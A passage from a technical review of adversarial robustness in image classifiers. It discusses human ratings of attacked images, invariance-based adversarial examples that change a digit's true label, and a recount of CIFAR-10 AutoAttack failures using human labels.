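|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv (colour) | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 93–96% |
| cAdv (colour) | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 75–88% |
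| NCF (colour) | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 66–92% |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 53–73% |
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 85–91% |
| ACA (diffusion) | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 27–36% |

People noticed every attack. The smallest gap between ratings of attacked and unaltered images was 1.11 (for AdvPP), well above the tolerance of 0.2. Participants in the AdvPP and ACA sessions were less sure about the unaltered photographs, perhaps because the attacked ones made them more suspicious.

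The ratings compare the attacks on different sets of photographs. AdvPP succeeded on only 241, presumably those where the network was easiest to mislead, while NCF succeeded on more than 2,700. If AdvPP had been strengthened until it succeeded as often as NCF, its images would probably have looked worse.

An additional study with 50 rating sessions supports the same conclusion. It tested an attack that uses several other networks and looks for the smallest sufficient change. The attack succeeded on 3.6% of the photographs and had a mean rating of −0.52. Across the seven attacks, the rank correlation between success rate and rating is about −0.9, which suggests a negative relationship, although Fazlija and colleagues conclude that success against the model does not correlate with how real the images look. Seven attacks is a small sample, but a negative relationship is what one would expect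 if only large edits usually fool a robust model.

Computed measures of image quality could not replace the human ratings. A score combining these measures ranked NCF first and ACA last, although people found NCF's images the most obviously edited.

### What the ratings leave unmeasured

Participants rated only whether an image looked modified, so the study can't show how many of the network's counted errors were real. They had instructions to look for unnatural colours, odd edges, faulty pixels and added or removed objects. A red lizard and a lizard crudely replaced by a frog could therefore both get a −2.

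According to the descriptions of the images, DiffAttack mostly altered edges in the background, made textures too smooth, or damaged written text, while AdvPP sharpened edges and deformed the background. Both kinds of edits may well leave the main object recognisable. ACA often produced an entirely new image that only vaguely resembled the original, with the main object drawn abstractly.

The four other networks provide more indirect evidence. On NCF's images, two of them still gave the original class more than 91% of the time. With 1,000 classes to choose from, they could hardly do this unless most of the images still contained clear features of that class, so people probably still see it in most of them too. On ACA's images, none of the four networks got more than 36% right, and all four were wrong on 53% of the images that people rated.

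ACA's result has two plausible explanations, and the ratings can't distinguish between them. The images may no longer show the original object, in which case the robust network was often right to change its answer. Or people may still recognise the object in its abstract form while all the networks fail, which would be a serious weakness shared by several kinds of network.

I expect that ACA changed many more labels than NCF, even though people rated ACA's images as more real. If so, how edited an attack's images look is a poor guide to whether the attack preserves the label.

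Measuring this directly would not be very expensive. Fazlija and colleagues put the cost of rating one attack at about £215. A similar study could ask participants whether each image still shows its original class, such as a green lizard, since searching a list of 1,000 classes for every image would be impractical. This would measure how often the original label no longer applied. The study would also have to ask about the class the network predicted after the attack to find out whether that prediction was correct.

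## Images that change class while the model's answer stays the same

Every attack described so far searches for a picture on which the model changes its answer. A robustness test counts the model as correct whenever it keeps its answer, even if people now see another class in the picture, so the test places no limit on how many of these pictures a classifier gets wrong. For example, a program that answers "3" to every image has no ordinary adversarial examples, because no change to a picture of a 3 will alter its answer, but it is wrong when someone turns the 3 into an 8.

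Two groups described this failure in 2018. In *Adversarial Attack Type I*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018) turned a handwritten 3 into an 8 that a classifier with 98.64% accuracy still labeled a 3. They attribute such failures to missing features, which people use but the model ignores, and ordinary adversarial examples to unnecessary features, which only the model uses. In one of their examples, each input is a list of 100 numbers, and its class depends on whether its length (the square root of the sum of squares) is 0.8 or 1. They trained a network that used only 90 of the 100 directions, and its error rate on 100,000 random test inputs was below 1 in 10,000. Adding a perpendicular component of length 0.6 in the other 10 directions to an input of length 0.8 changes its class, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. The network's answer stays the same because it doesn't use those directions.

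Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, introduced the name "invariance-based adversarial examples" and found them for ImageNet photographs. They built a network that turns an image into an equally long list of outputs without losing information, so it can run backwards. The first 1,000 outputs are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the class scores of one photograph with the ignored outputs of another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities as the first. The network was about as accurate as a standard ResNet-18, so it wasn't simply a bad classifier. They also used a gradient-based search to produce similar pictures for an ordinary ResNet-152, where the class scores matched approximately.

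### Why the definition needs a limit

Under the 2018 definition, the altered image must have a different true label from the original but produce the same output from the network, where "output" can mean a hidden layer, the class scores or the final answer. The definition doesn't limit the size of the change.

As Tramèr and colleagues point out, the attack is trivial if only the model's final answer must stay the same and there is no limit on how much the image can change. Suppose a classifier mistakes one 8 in the test set for a 3. That unmodified 8 is then an invariance-based example for every 3 in the collection, although the attacker has only found an ordinary mistake.

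If there is no limit on how much an attacker can change an image, sensitivity-based and invariance-based adversarial examples cover the same pictures. A picture of an 8 that the model calls a 3 is sensitivity-based if the attacker started from an 8, and invariance-based if the attacker started from a 3. Jacobsen and colleagues call this difference a "change of reference".

Tramèr and colleagues therefore require the altered image $x^*$ to stay within a budget of a correctly classified original $x$:

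$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \notin \{\mathcal{O}(x), \bot\}, \qquad \|x^* - x\| \le \varepsilon$$

An image that people can no longer label does not count as having changed class. If every change within the budget preserves the true label, no image can change class while the model's answer stays the same.

### Why no single radius works

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if, from any image, every image with the same label is closer than every image with a different label. With such a distance, a budget could separate harmless changes from changes of class. Pixel distances are not aligned. In one of their ImageNet examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple is a change of L2 size 19, yet random noise of the same size is imperceptible.

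Suppose, then, that the closest image with a different label is at a distance of 3 from some photograph of a cat, and that another image at a distance of 5 still shows a cat. There are three ways to choose the budget for robust training:

- With a budget of 2, training puts no constraint on the image at distance 5. The model may misclassify it, which would be an ordinary adversarial example.
- With a budget of 4, a fully robust model has to answer "cat" for the image at distance 3, which no longer shows one. The image at distance 5 is still outside the budget.
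- With a budget of 6, the model gets the image at distance 5 right, but it still has to be wrong about the image at distance 3.

A small budget makes a mistake possible, but a budget that is too large guarantees one if the model is robust throughout it. The model will give the same answer even for an image within the budget whose true label has changed.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that building an aligned distance, which would solve the problem, is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Given an aligned distance, a classifier can store one labelled example per class, which for MNIST means ten digits, and give each new image the label of the closest example. If the image is a 7, the stored 7 is closest by the definition of alignment, because it has the same label and the other nine do not. This classifier never makes a mistake on an image that shows a digit. Conversely, given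 a perfect classifier, we can define an aligned distance as 0 between two images that it labels the same and 1 between two that it labels differently.

The lemma rules out a shortcut to a perfect distance, but it leaves open whether an imperfect distance could be much better than pixel distance, which might be enough for a benchmark.

### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, the only dataset on which researchers had trained networks to resist large perturbations. MNIST pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and these networks withstand L-infinity changes of 0.3 or 0.4, roughly ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

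Their attack never consults the network. It looks for the smallest change that gives a digit a new true label, on the expectation that a robust network will not react to it. For an L0 budget, which limits the number of changed pixels, the attack on an 8 works as follows:

1. Take the training images of every other digit, and rotate them by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 of the 28 pixels, slant them by up to 20% and resize them by up to 50%. These edits should not change what the digits are.
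2. Find the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. It might be a 3 that lies almost exactly on top of the 8.
3. Mark the pixels that differ by more than half the range, and group them into clusters.
4. Apply every possible combination of clusters to the 8. Three clusters give eight candidates. One may erase the left side of the 8, which is all that a 3 needs, while another also thickens the bottom for no purpose.
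5. Score the candidates with an image generator trained on digits, which estimates how likely each one is as an example of its class, and use the score to choose among them.

The last steps halve the number of changed pixels on average. Successful images differed from the original in about 26 of 784 pixels. The simpler L-infinity version picks a suitable target, such as a 7 or a 4 when the original is a 1, and moves every pixel towards it as far as the budget allows.

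One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered.

| Altered digits | Share with a new label |
|---|---|
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The counts behind the first figure add up to 107 images instead of 100. An earlier version of the study, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), suggests why. Its text reports 48 digits on which at least 70% of people agreed on a new label, 34 with the old label and 18 without agreement, which makes 100. Its table, however, gives 55% for these digits, and 21% for the L-infinity digits where the text has 14. The higher figures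 probably count plurality votes, the rule both papers used to select digits for testing classifiers. If so, the automated attacks were somewhat less successful under the 70% rule than the table suggests.

The hand-made digits are better evidence of what a budget permits, because a weak search can miss changes that exist. At a budget of 0.4, a person could change the label more than twice as often as the program, but at 0.3 even a person usually failed. Contrast probably explains much of this jump. To hide a white stroke on a black background, an attacker darkens the stroke and brightens its surroundings. A budget of 0.3 leaves the stroke at 0.7 and the background at 0.3, a difference of 0.4. A budget of 0.4 leaves them at 0.6 and 0.4, a difference of only 0.2.

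A network can be robust to pixel changes of up to 0.4 without understanding digits any better. In an example from the 2019 paper, a classifier first turns every pixel above 0.5 white and all others black. Almost all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.4 hardly ever affects what the network receives. The network can therefore receive exactly the same input for an original 1 and an altered version that a person sees as a 4.

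### How the classifiers did

Tramèr and colleagues ran several published classifiers on the digits whose label had changed. The table shows how often each classifier agreed with the new label people gave, alongside its usual robust accuracy, which is measured against the original labels under an ordinary attack. Binary-ABS is a defence that uses black-and-white inputs.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement with people at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Agreement with people at 0.4 |
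|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

The undefended network ranks worst of the three by the usual score but best on the relabelled digits. However, the samples are small. Only 21 digits changed their label at 0.3, so the difference between 0% and 33% comes from seven images.

The comparison also depends on the choice of undefended network. In the earlier version of the study, the undefended network agreed with people on 54% of the relabelled L0 digits and none of the L-infinity ones, so it did no better than some of the robust classifiers. In the later version, a ResNet-18 agreed with people on 80% of the L0 digits.

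In another experiment that avoids this problem, Tramèr and colleagues trained the same network design with L-infinity budgets from 0 to 0.4 and tested each version on the relabelled digits. Agreement with people fell as the training budget rose. Training also did harm at sizes of change where it gave little protection. A network trained at 0.2 kept only 6% robust accuracy against ordinary attacks at 0.3, yet it did worse than an undefended network on digits altered by 0.3 or more. Even training with budgets below 0.1 made networks more vulnerable to the relabelled digits, although changes that small are unlikely to alter many labels.

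### A valid certificate for the wrong property

The network with a mathematical proof mentioned earlier, which kept its old answer on 96 of 100 automated digits and agreed with people on 63, has a certificate for a budget of 0.4. For 87% of the test digits, it guarantees that

$$f(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_\infty \le 0.4$$

On the 50 digits altered by hand, the network agreed with people only 12% of the time, and guessing would give 10%. (The introduction of the paper puts the agreement on automated digits at 60%, but the section with the results has 63%.)

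The proof is still correct for these digits, because it covers only the network's answers and the original label $y$, not the oracle's label for $x'$. If $x'$ now shows a different digit, the certificate still guarantees the answer $y$, and therefore guarantees that the network is wrong.

The researcher altered 50 digits by hand and changed the true label of 88% of them without exceeding the budget. If that share holds for the whole test set, 12% of digits lack such a change and 13% lack a certificate, so at least 75% have both. The network is provably wrong on an altered version of each of these digits within the budget. Its robust accuracy at 0.4, measured against people's labels, is therefore at most about 25%, compared with a certified 87%. The estimate is rough because it relies on so few digits. A stronger proof would only lower the bound, to 12% if the certificate covered every test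 digit.

### Features that are too robust

These networks are highly accurate on ordinary test images, although a network whose answers don't depend on the true class should do badly on them. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with overly robust features, which predict the label well within a dataset but persist under image changes large enough to change the true label.

Their mathematical model resembles the earlier example with one visible feature and many faint ones. Each input belongs to class +1 or −1. The first feature, $x_1$, is +0.5 or −0.5 and always has the sign of the class, and people judge only by this feature. The second, $x_2$, is +1 or −1 and has the right sign with probability

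$$\frac{1 + 1/k}{2}$$

In the real world, $k$ is large. With $k = 100$, the second feature is right 50.5% of the time, so it is nearly useless. But people who assemble a dataset leave out odd cases, which strengthens accidental correlations. In the model, this brings $k$ close to 1, and with $k = 1.02$ the second feature is right 99% of the time.

With a budget of 0.99, an attacker can reverse $x_1$, which takes a change of just over 0.5, but not $x_2$, which would take a change of 1. The table omits the small share of wrong labels in the full model.

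| Feature the classifier uses | Accuracy on unaltered inputs | Attacked, original labels | Attacked, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, which defines the class | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| $x_2$, an accident of the dataset | 99% | 99% | 0% |

A benchmark with this budget would rank the useless classifier first and give the perfect one a score of zero. Robust training would also favor the useless classifier, for the same reason that it discards faint features.

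MNIST contains features of this kind. For example, the number of bright pixels is presumably a weak predictor of whether a digit is an 8 in general, but it is fairly predictive in MNIST and withstands changes of 0.4. Robust training can exploit such features because MNIST contains only centred and straightened digits. If it included pairs of different digits that differ by less than the budget, robust training would require the network to give the same image two different labels, which no network could do.

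This suggests adding variety to the training images. If $x_2$ took random values during training, a classifier would have to use $x_1$. Tramèr and colleagues tried the equivalent for digits by training against an attacker who slightly rotates and shifts the image, then changes its pixels. High robust accuracy at large budgets became harder to reach, which is expected if many of the images within the budget no longer show the original digit. The resulting networks also agreed with people more often on relabelled digits, but with large budgets they still did worse than an undefended network.

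In their 2018 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem to the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which stops rewarding a network for using further evidence about the class once it has enough to predict the label. They proposed a loss with a second classifier, which is trained to predict the class from the outputs the first one ignores, and they trained the network to make this second classifier fail. The information about the class then has to go into the class scores. As a test, they added to each MNIST digit a single pixel whose position gave away the label, and removed it after training. Without the pixel, their reversible network had a 57% error rate after ordinary training and 35% with the new loss. The 38-point improvement they highlight is measured against an ordinary ResNet, which had a 74% error rate, so part of it comes from the type of network. They did not measure how the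 new loss affects robustness to ordinary attacks.

### Training on both kinds of example

Another remedy is to add relabelled images to adversarial training. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tried this with images from the automated attack, but objected that the labels it supplies are often wrong. They had ten people label 500 of the attack's digits and used the most common answer as each digit's label.

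The objection is plausible because fewer than four in ten of the automated L-infinity digits in the original study took on a new label, so assuming that every attack succeeded would mislabel most of them. But it doesn't affect the results of Tramèr and colleagues, who scored classifiers against human labels. Rauter and colleagues also give no error rate for the automatic labels, which they describe as the labels of the "starting input". If this means the original digit, training on these labels would teach a network to ignore changes of class, which is the fault the training was supposed to remove.

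They measured accuracy on unaltered digits, on 100 digits under an ordinary attack with a budget of 0.3, and on 100 of the hand-altered digits from the original study.

| Training | Unaltered | Ordinary attack | Hand-altered, people's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Standard, then automatic labels | 7.9% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
| Adversarial, then automatic labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
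| Standard, then human labels | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarial, then human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds at once, human labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The first two rows show the same trade-off with a different network. Training on both kinds at once gave the best compromise, though it lost some robustness to ordinary attacks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the share $\psi$ of expected attacks that change the true label. The combined accuracy is $71\psi + 79(1-\psi)$ for the network trained on both kinds and $57.9\psi + 88.9(1-\psi)$ for the adversarially trained one, so the former is more accurate when $\psi$ exceeds 43%. Above 90%, standard training is better than either.

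Automatic labels greatly reduced accuracy, but the results are hard to interpret. Accuracy on unaltered digits was 7.9%, which is worse than random guessing, and a modest number of wrong labels would not explain that. The gains from human labels are more believable but small. On the hand-altered digits, the network trained on both kinds classified about 13 more out of every 100 correctly than the adversarially trained one, and its accuracy fluctuated a good deal during training.

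### A test with known true labels

All the digit experiments rely on small groups of labellers. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) avoided using labellers by studying graph neural networks instead of image classifiers. These networks classify the nodes of a graph partly by their links, and attackers add or remove links.

They generated artificial graphs in which the probability of a link between two nodes depends on whether the nodes belong to the same class. From these probabilities, they could calculate a node's most likely class after any edit, which they used as its true label. Every graph neural network they tested kept its answer after enough edits had changed the true label. They call this over-robustness and found that it made up a considerable part of the robustness that the conventional score measures.

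Giving the networks the known labels of other nodes greatly reduced the problem without lowering accuracy or robustness to ordinary attacks. Gosch and colleagues also prove that a classifier can have both the best possible accuracy and perfect robustness, if robustness means changing its answer exactly when the true label changes. This agrees with the argument about distances. The trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from requiring the same answer across a region where the true label varies.

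### Photographs

How much of this applies to photographs depends mainly on how large a change is allowed. Replacing the goldfinch took an L2 change of 19, about six times the limit of 3 usually used in robust training on ImageNet, so that training does not force a network to ignore such a replacement. Replacing a small object takes a smaller change. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite defences that aim for robustness to changes of 32/255, and an earlier study in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers. A network that kept its original answers at 32/255 would therefore probably be wrong about many images. The evidence for such errors is much weaker at the standard 8/255.

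*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) proves that for any way of dividing all $n \times n$ images into classes, changes of L2 size proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ can move nearly every image in all but at most one class out of its class. The largest possible change grows in proportion to $n$, so $\sqrt{n}$ is relatively small for big images. The theorem should apply to people's labels too, if "no label" counts as a class, which is a reason to expect that large perturbation budgets allow changes to the true label. But the theorem concerns nearly all possible images, most of which look like static, and photographs could be among the exceptions.

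For networks trained on photographs, the most detailed search comes from Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*. They start from a photograph of, say, a goose and move it towards a photograph of a dog while the network continues to answer "goose". If $\Delta$ is the remaining difference between the two pictures and $g$ is the gradient of the loss for "goose", each step is

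$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \eta\left(\Delta - \frac{g \cdot \Delta}{\|g\|^2}\, g\right)$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. The subtraction removes the part of the movement that would change the loss, and a small correction then keeps the network's confidence high. For a standard ResNet-50, the final pictures differed from the target photographs by a typical 2 steps out of 255 per value, and the network still gave the original class with high confidence. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the typical difference was about 7 steps.

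These pictures look like dogs, so "goose" is wrong. But the search doesn't limit how far they can differ from the goose, so it has the same problem as the 2018 definition. If a standard network classifies a dog photograph as a goose after a change of 2 steps per value, that photograph is also an ordinary adversarial example of a dog. The search therefore reveals little about blindness that ordinary attacks hadn't already shown.

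Balasubramanian and colleagues also measured confidence across blends of the original photograph and two of the final pictures. Average confidence in the original class was 0.83 for the robust ResNet-50 and 0.56 for the standard one, which they take as evidence that adversarial training makes the network less sensitive. For a vision transformer the order was reversed, with 0.59 for the robust version and 0.68 for the standard one. Nobody labelled the blends, and "goose" may well be the correct label for a picture that is partly goose.

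Other work on photographs suggests that robust training can make networks more sensitive to changes that people notice. *Model metamers* are images built to produce the same activity in some layer of a network as a real photograph. According to a summary in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), a 2023 study by Feather and colleagues tested over a dozen networks and found that people could hardly recognise metamers made from deep layers. Adversarial training improved recognition more than anything else they tried, though recognition remained incomplete. This does not contradict the digit results, because metamers can be arbitrarily far from the photograph and most of the deep ones look like noise, so they have no new label. Tramèr and colleagues similarly point out that a robust network's internal scores may separate very different images better than a standard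 network's, even while its final answer stays the same across a budget that is too large.

In the newest human experiment, Reznik and colleagues tested four robust ImageNet networks on pictures far from any training photograph. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that one network assigned to one class and another network to a different class, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two classes, without a time limit. Each network agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made to target it, while a person's choice matched that of the majority of the other participants about 86% of the time.

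The design fixes the four networks' average agreement with people at chance, 50%, because on every picture one of the two networks must match a person's choice and the other must not. The results do show that none of the four stood out as closer to people. Seventeen other robust networks, which had no part in making the pictures, give a fairer measure. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, and people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

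These pictures show that robust networks misjudge images that people classify consistently. Among the seventeen networks, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often. The pictures have no original, so they aren't invariance-based examples in the bounded sense.

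## How many counted failures are images that people relabel

Most of the relabelled images described so far came from attacks with budgets far above the usual one, or from searches designed to change the true label. The standard CIFAR-10 test, AutoAttack at 8/255, uses neither. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the images counted as failures for the most robust CIFAR-10 model of 2024, which they had trained themselves. Theirs seems to be the only full count of how many such images people relabel.

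### Four raters and 2,629 images

Their network has 366 million weights and was trained on 500 million images, mostly synthetic. It correctly classifies 93.68% of the 10,000 test images when they are unaltered and 73.71% under AutoAttack, which leaves 2,629 failures. The network gets 632 of these wrong even without an attack, so the attack causes the other 1,997.

Three members of the research team labelled all 2,629 attacked images at their own pace. For each image, they had to choose one of the ten classes and mark their confidence as low or high. After seeing each attacked image, they also labelled the unaltered photograph. GPT-4 served as a fourth rater for the attacked images only.

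On average, the three people gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked images. This was about 25 percentage points below their accuracy on the unaltered versions, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21 points. GPT-4 gave the original label to 44% of the attacked images.

Bartoldson and colleagues then called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. They didn't accept a single match without high confidence because raters with low confidence were often right, and some of those answers must have been lucky guesses. Under this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

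The rule is lenient. If an image looks equally like a horse and a dog, and each of four raters picks one of the two at random, it passes 69% of the time, compared with only about 5% if they guess evenly among ten classes. An image labeled "horse" also passes if one person confidently answers "horse" and the other three raters answer "dog", although a plurality vote would relabel it. GPT-4's answers can only make more images valid, because wrong answers don't count against an image. Even on the images that passed, the average person was wrong about 17% of the time.

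On 39% of the 727 invalid images, or about 284, the network and at least two of the three people gave the same wrong class. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive. Their examples include a cat that became a bird and a horse that became a dog. Random guessing can't explain this much agreement, since people who picked each class with equal probability would have matched the network this way on only about 20 images.

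Invalid images of the other type are called "ambiguous" because they show no object clearly. The remaining 443 images could also include some that people agreed on but the network classified differently, such as an image that people labeled "deer" and the network labeled "bird".

In about 11% of the counted failures, people and the network give the image the same new class. In another 17%, the image no longer shows the original class clearly enough to pass the rule. The remaining 72% are ordinary errors.

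### Four scores from the same labels

The corrected robust accuracy depends on what one does with the 727 invalid images.

| Treatment of the invalid images | Calculation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count all 727 as failures, as the benchmark does | 7,371 / 10,000 | 73.7% |
| Count the 284 shared answers as correct and the other 443 as failures | 7,655 / 10,000 | 76.6% |
| Remove all 727 | 7,371 / 9,273 | 79.5% |
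| Count the 284 as correct and remove the other 443 | 7,655 / 9,557 | 80.1% |

Bartoldson and colleagues report the 79.5% figure (79.49% before rounding). It is higher than 76.6% because removing a failure from the test raises the score almost as much as counting it as a success. Removing 727 failures has the same effect as keeping them and counting 79.5% of them, or 578 images, as correct. Counting only the shared answers as correct adds 284.

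The 79.5% is the share of attacked images on which the network keeps the original label, among those where that label still fits. The network gets no credit for agreeing with people on a deceptive image, so it would get the same score if it answered at random on those images. The 76.6% is the share of all attacked images on which the network gives either the original label or the new one that people see. On this measure, the network still loses points for images that nobody can classify.

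The correction formula given earlier yields 80.1% if all 443 remaining images have no label and none of the 7,371 successes changed class. If people saw a clear new class in some of the 443 and the network missed it, those images are true errors and the figure is lower. It would be 76.6% if all 443 were true errors.

The 1,902 failures on valid images remain after all of these corrections. Even by the count most favorable to the network, it misclassifies one in five attacked images.

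### The ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how far larger networks and more data could raise the score. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted a formula to the loss under attack. For synthetic images as good as real ones, it is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. As both grow without limit, the first two terms vanish and the loss approaches 0.48. A second fitted line converts loss into accuracy:

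$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

At a loss of 0.48, the accuracy is 89.8%.

Their estimate of human accuracy is almost the same. The average person gave the original label to about 1,675 of the 2,629 attacked images. If people would also get right the 7,371 images that the network got right, their total is 9,046 out of 10,000, or 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that the attack makes about 10% of images invalid, so neither people nor networks can do much better than 90%. They estimate that reaching 90% by scale alone would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

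The match is suggestive, but some of it is probably luck. Another formula, fitted to more of the study's training runs, has a minimum loss of 0.52, or 86.8% by the same conversion. With images from one of the study's best actual generators, the first formula levels off at a loss of 0.56, or 83.8%. These figures all extrapolate well beyond the data, since no network in the study came near 90%. The accuracies used for the conversion were also measured with a PGD attack that is slightly weaker than AutoAttack and typically gives results about one point higher.

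The human figure of 90.46% depends on the network under attack. AutoAttack would make different images from a stronger network, and if that network's gradients matched human vision more closely, more of those images might change class. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the figure doesn't measure how well people would do if an attack targeted them directly. Such an attack could exploit weaknesses that people have and the network lacks.

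### Mistakes without an attack

If the drop was 25 points, people were right on about 89% of the unaltered versions and wrong on about 11%. These photographs are harder than average, because the network failed on all of them. Some are blurry, and a few may have the wrong official label.

The raw human error therefore overstates the effect of the attack. The average person mislabelled about 954 attacked images, or 9.5% of the test set, but the 25-point drop corresponds to about 660 images, or 6.6%. The count of 727 has the same problem because the validity rule uses only answers to the attacked versions. A photograph that people could never identify counts as invalid even if the attack did nothing to it. For an attacked image to count as invalid, a better rule would also require that people recognise the original.

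Fazlija and colleagues chose easy photographs for their ImageNet study partly so that attackers would not get adversarial examples "for free" from photographs the classifier already got wrong. In the CIFAR-10 study, up to 632 of the 2,629 failures were of this kind. If AutoAttack left those photographs unchanged, the whole drop comes from the other 1,997, and the average drop among them is about 33 points.

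The choice of raters could bias the result in either direction. Three people are too few to show how a larger group would divide over an ambiguous image. They knew CIFAR-10 well, which may have helped them recognise blurry objects, and they presumably knew that every image had fooled the network. The instructions on the labelling page were to guess the "perturbed image" and to mark low confidence if the label was very hard to deduce. A rater who saw a dog but suspected a trick might answer "horse", and a relabelled image would then go uncounted. Bartoldson and colleagues put some of the images in an online quiz so that others could add to the estimate.

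### Changes that the study did not look for

Nobody labelled the 7,371 images that the network got right, so the count leaves out any of those that people would relabel. If people relabelled only 284 of them, or 3.9%, that would cancel the credit for the shared answers and return the score to 73.7%.

Having people label these images would be a start, but AutoAttack isn't designed to find changes that alter people's answers and not the classifier's. Finding those would take a search like the one Tramèr and colleagues ran on handwritten digits. There may be few such changes at 8/255, but nobody has measured this for CIFAR-10.

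A more serious problem is that AutoAttack provides only one altered image for each photograph. If it turns a horse into something that people and the network both call a dog, the network has made no error on that image. But the network may already have answered "dog" at half the budget, when people still saw a horse, and that would be an ordinary failure within the rules of the test. Such cases are probably common, because Gaziv and colleagues found that people needed about twice as large a change as a robust network before they changed their answers.

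A stricter score would count the network as robust on a photograph only if it is right on every valid image within the budget. Let $v$ be the share of the 727 photographs for which some valid image within the budget fools the network. The score is then

$$\frac{7{,}371 + (1-v)\cdot 727}{10{,}000}$$

The stricter score equals 73.7% if all 727 photographs have such an image and 81.0% if none do. Removing the photographs from the test leaves $v$ unknown. I expect $v$ to be closer to 1 than to 0, which would make the original 73.7% a better estimate of the stricter score than the corrected 79.5%. Researchers could test this by running the attack again on the 727 photographs at smaller budgets and asking people to label the resulting images.

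Removing images also makes networks hard to compare. Bartoldson and colleagues could remove only images on which their own network had failed. Suppose another network also has 7,371 successes, but 200 of them are on the 727 removed images. It would score 7,171 out of 9,273, or 77.3%, on the reduced test and look worse than the first network, even though the two did equally well on the full test. A fair comparison needs human labels for each network's own attacked images.

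### Photographs with more than one correct label

People can also accept a model's new answer when the attack has not changed what the picture shows. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) attacked a ResNet-101 that had not been adversarially trained, using photographs from 20 ImageNet classes. The attack took at most ten steps of 0.001, for a total change of at most about 2.5/255 if pixel values ran from 0 to 1. It reduced the network's accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%.

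Five crowd workers looked at each attacked photograph and said whether the network's answer was relevant to it. Stock and Cisse counted the answer as correct if at least four of the five said yes. The workers accepted 22.01% of the answers, which lowered the network's error under attack from 92.04% to 76.78%.

These numbers are consistent if the 22.01% refers only to photographs that the network classified correctly before the attack. The attack changed the network's classification from right to wrong on 69.35% of all the photographs, and 22.01% of that is 15.26 percentage points, which is the difference between the two error rates.

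Stock and Cisse explain the 22% by pointing out that many ImageNet photographs contain several things on the class list. A picture labelled "airliner" also shows a wing. In one of their examples, the attack changed the network's answer from "jeep" to "ambulance", and the vehicle had a red cross on it. Both labels can fit such a photograph before and after the attack. The 22% is not the share of photographs that changed class, because so small an attack on a standard network is very unlikely to draw a new object.

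The results on unaltered photographs support this. The same network's error on the full ImageNet validation set fell from 22.69% to 9.47% when answers that workers accepted were counted as correct, so workers accepted about 58% of the answers originally counted as errors. If the attack had been creating new objects, we would expect workers to accept a larger share of such answers on attacked images, but they accepted a much smaller share.

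The wording of the question matters too, because the workers judged only whether the network's answer was relevant and could say yes while still thinking the original label was correct. When Stock and Cisse showed them only the parts of the picture that contributed most to the network's answer, the acceptance rate rose from 22.01% to 30.80%. Some of that increase came from hiding the context. For example, people rejected "honeycomb" for a whole picture but found it plausible for a fragment.

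The CIFAR-10 raters had to choose one class from ten, and the photographs usually contain a single object, so their answers are much better evidence of a changed label than similar answers about ImageNet would be. A study of ImageNet would need to ask raters separately whether the original label and the network's new answer fit the image, to tell whether the new label has replaced the original or both are correct.

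### Later evidence and current leaderboards

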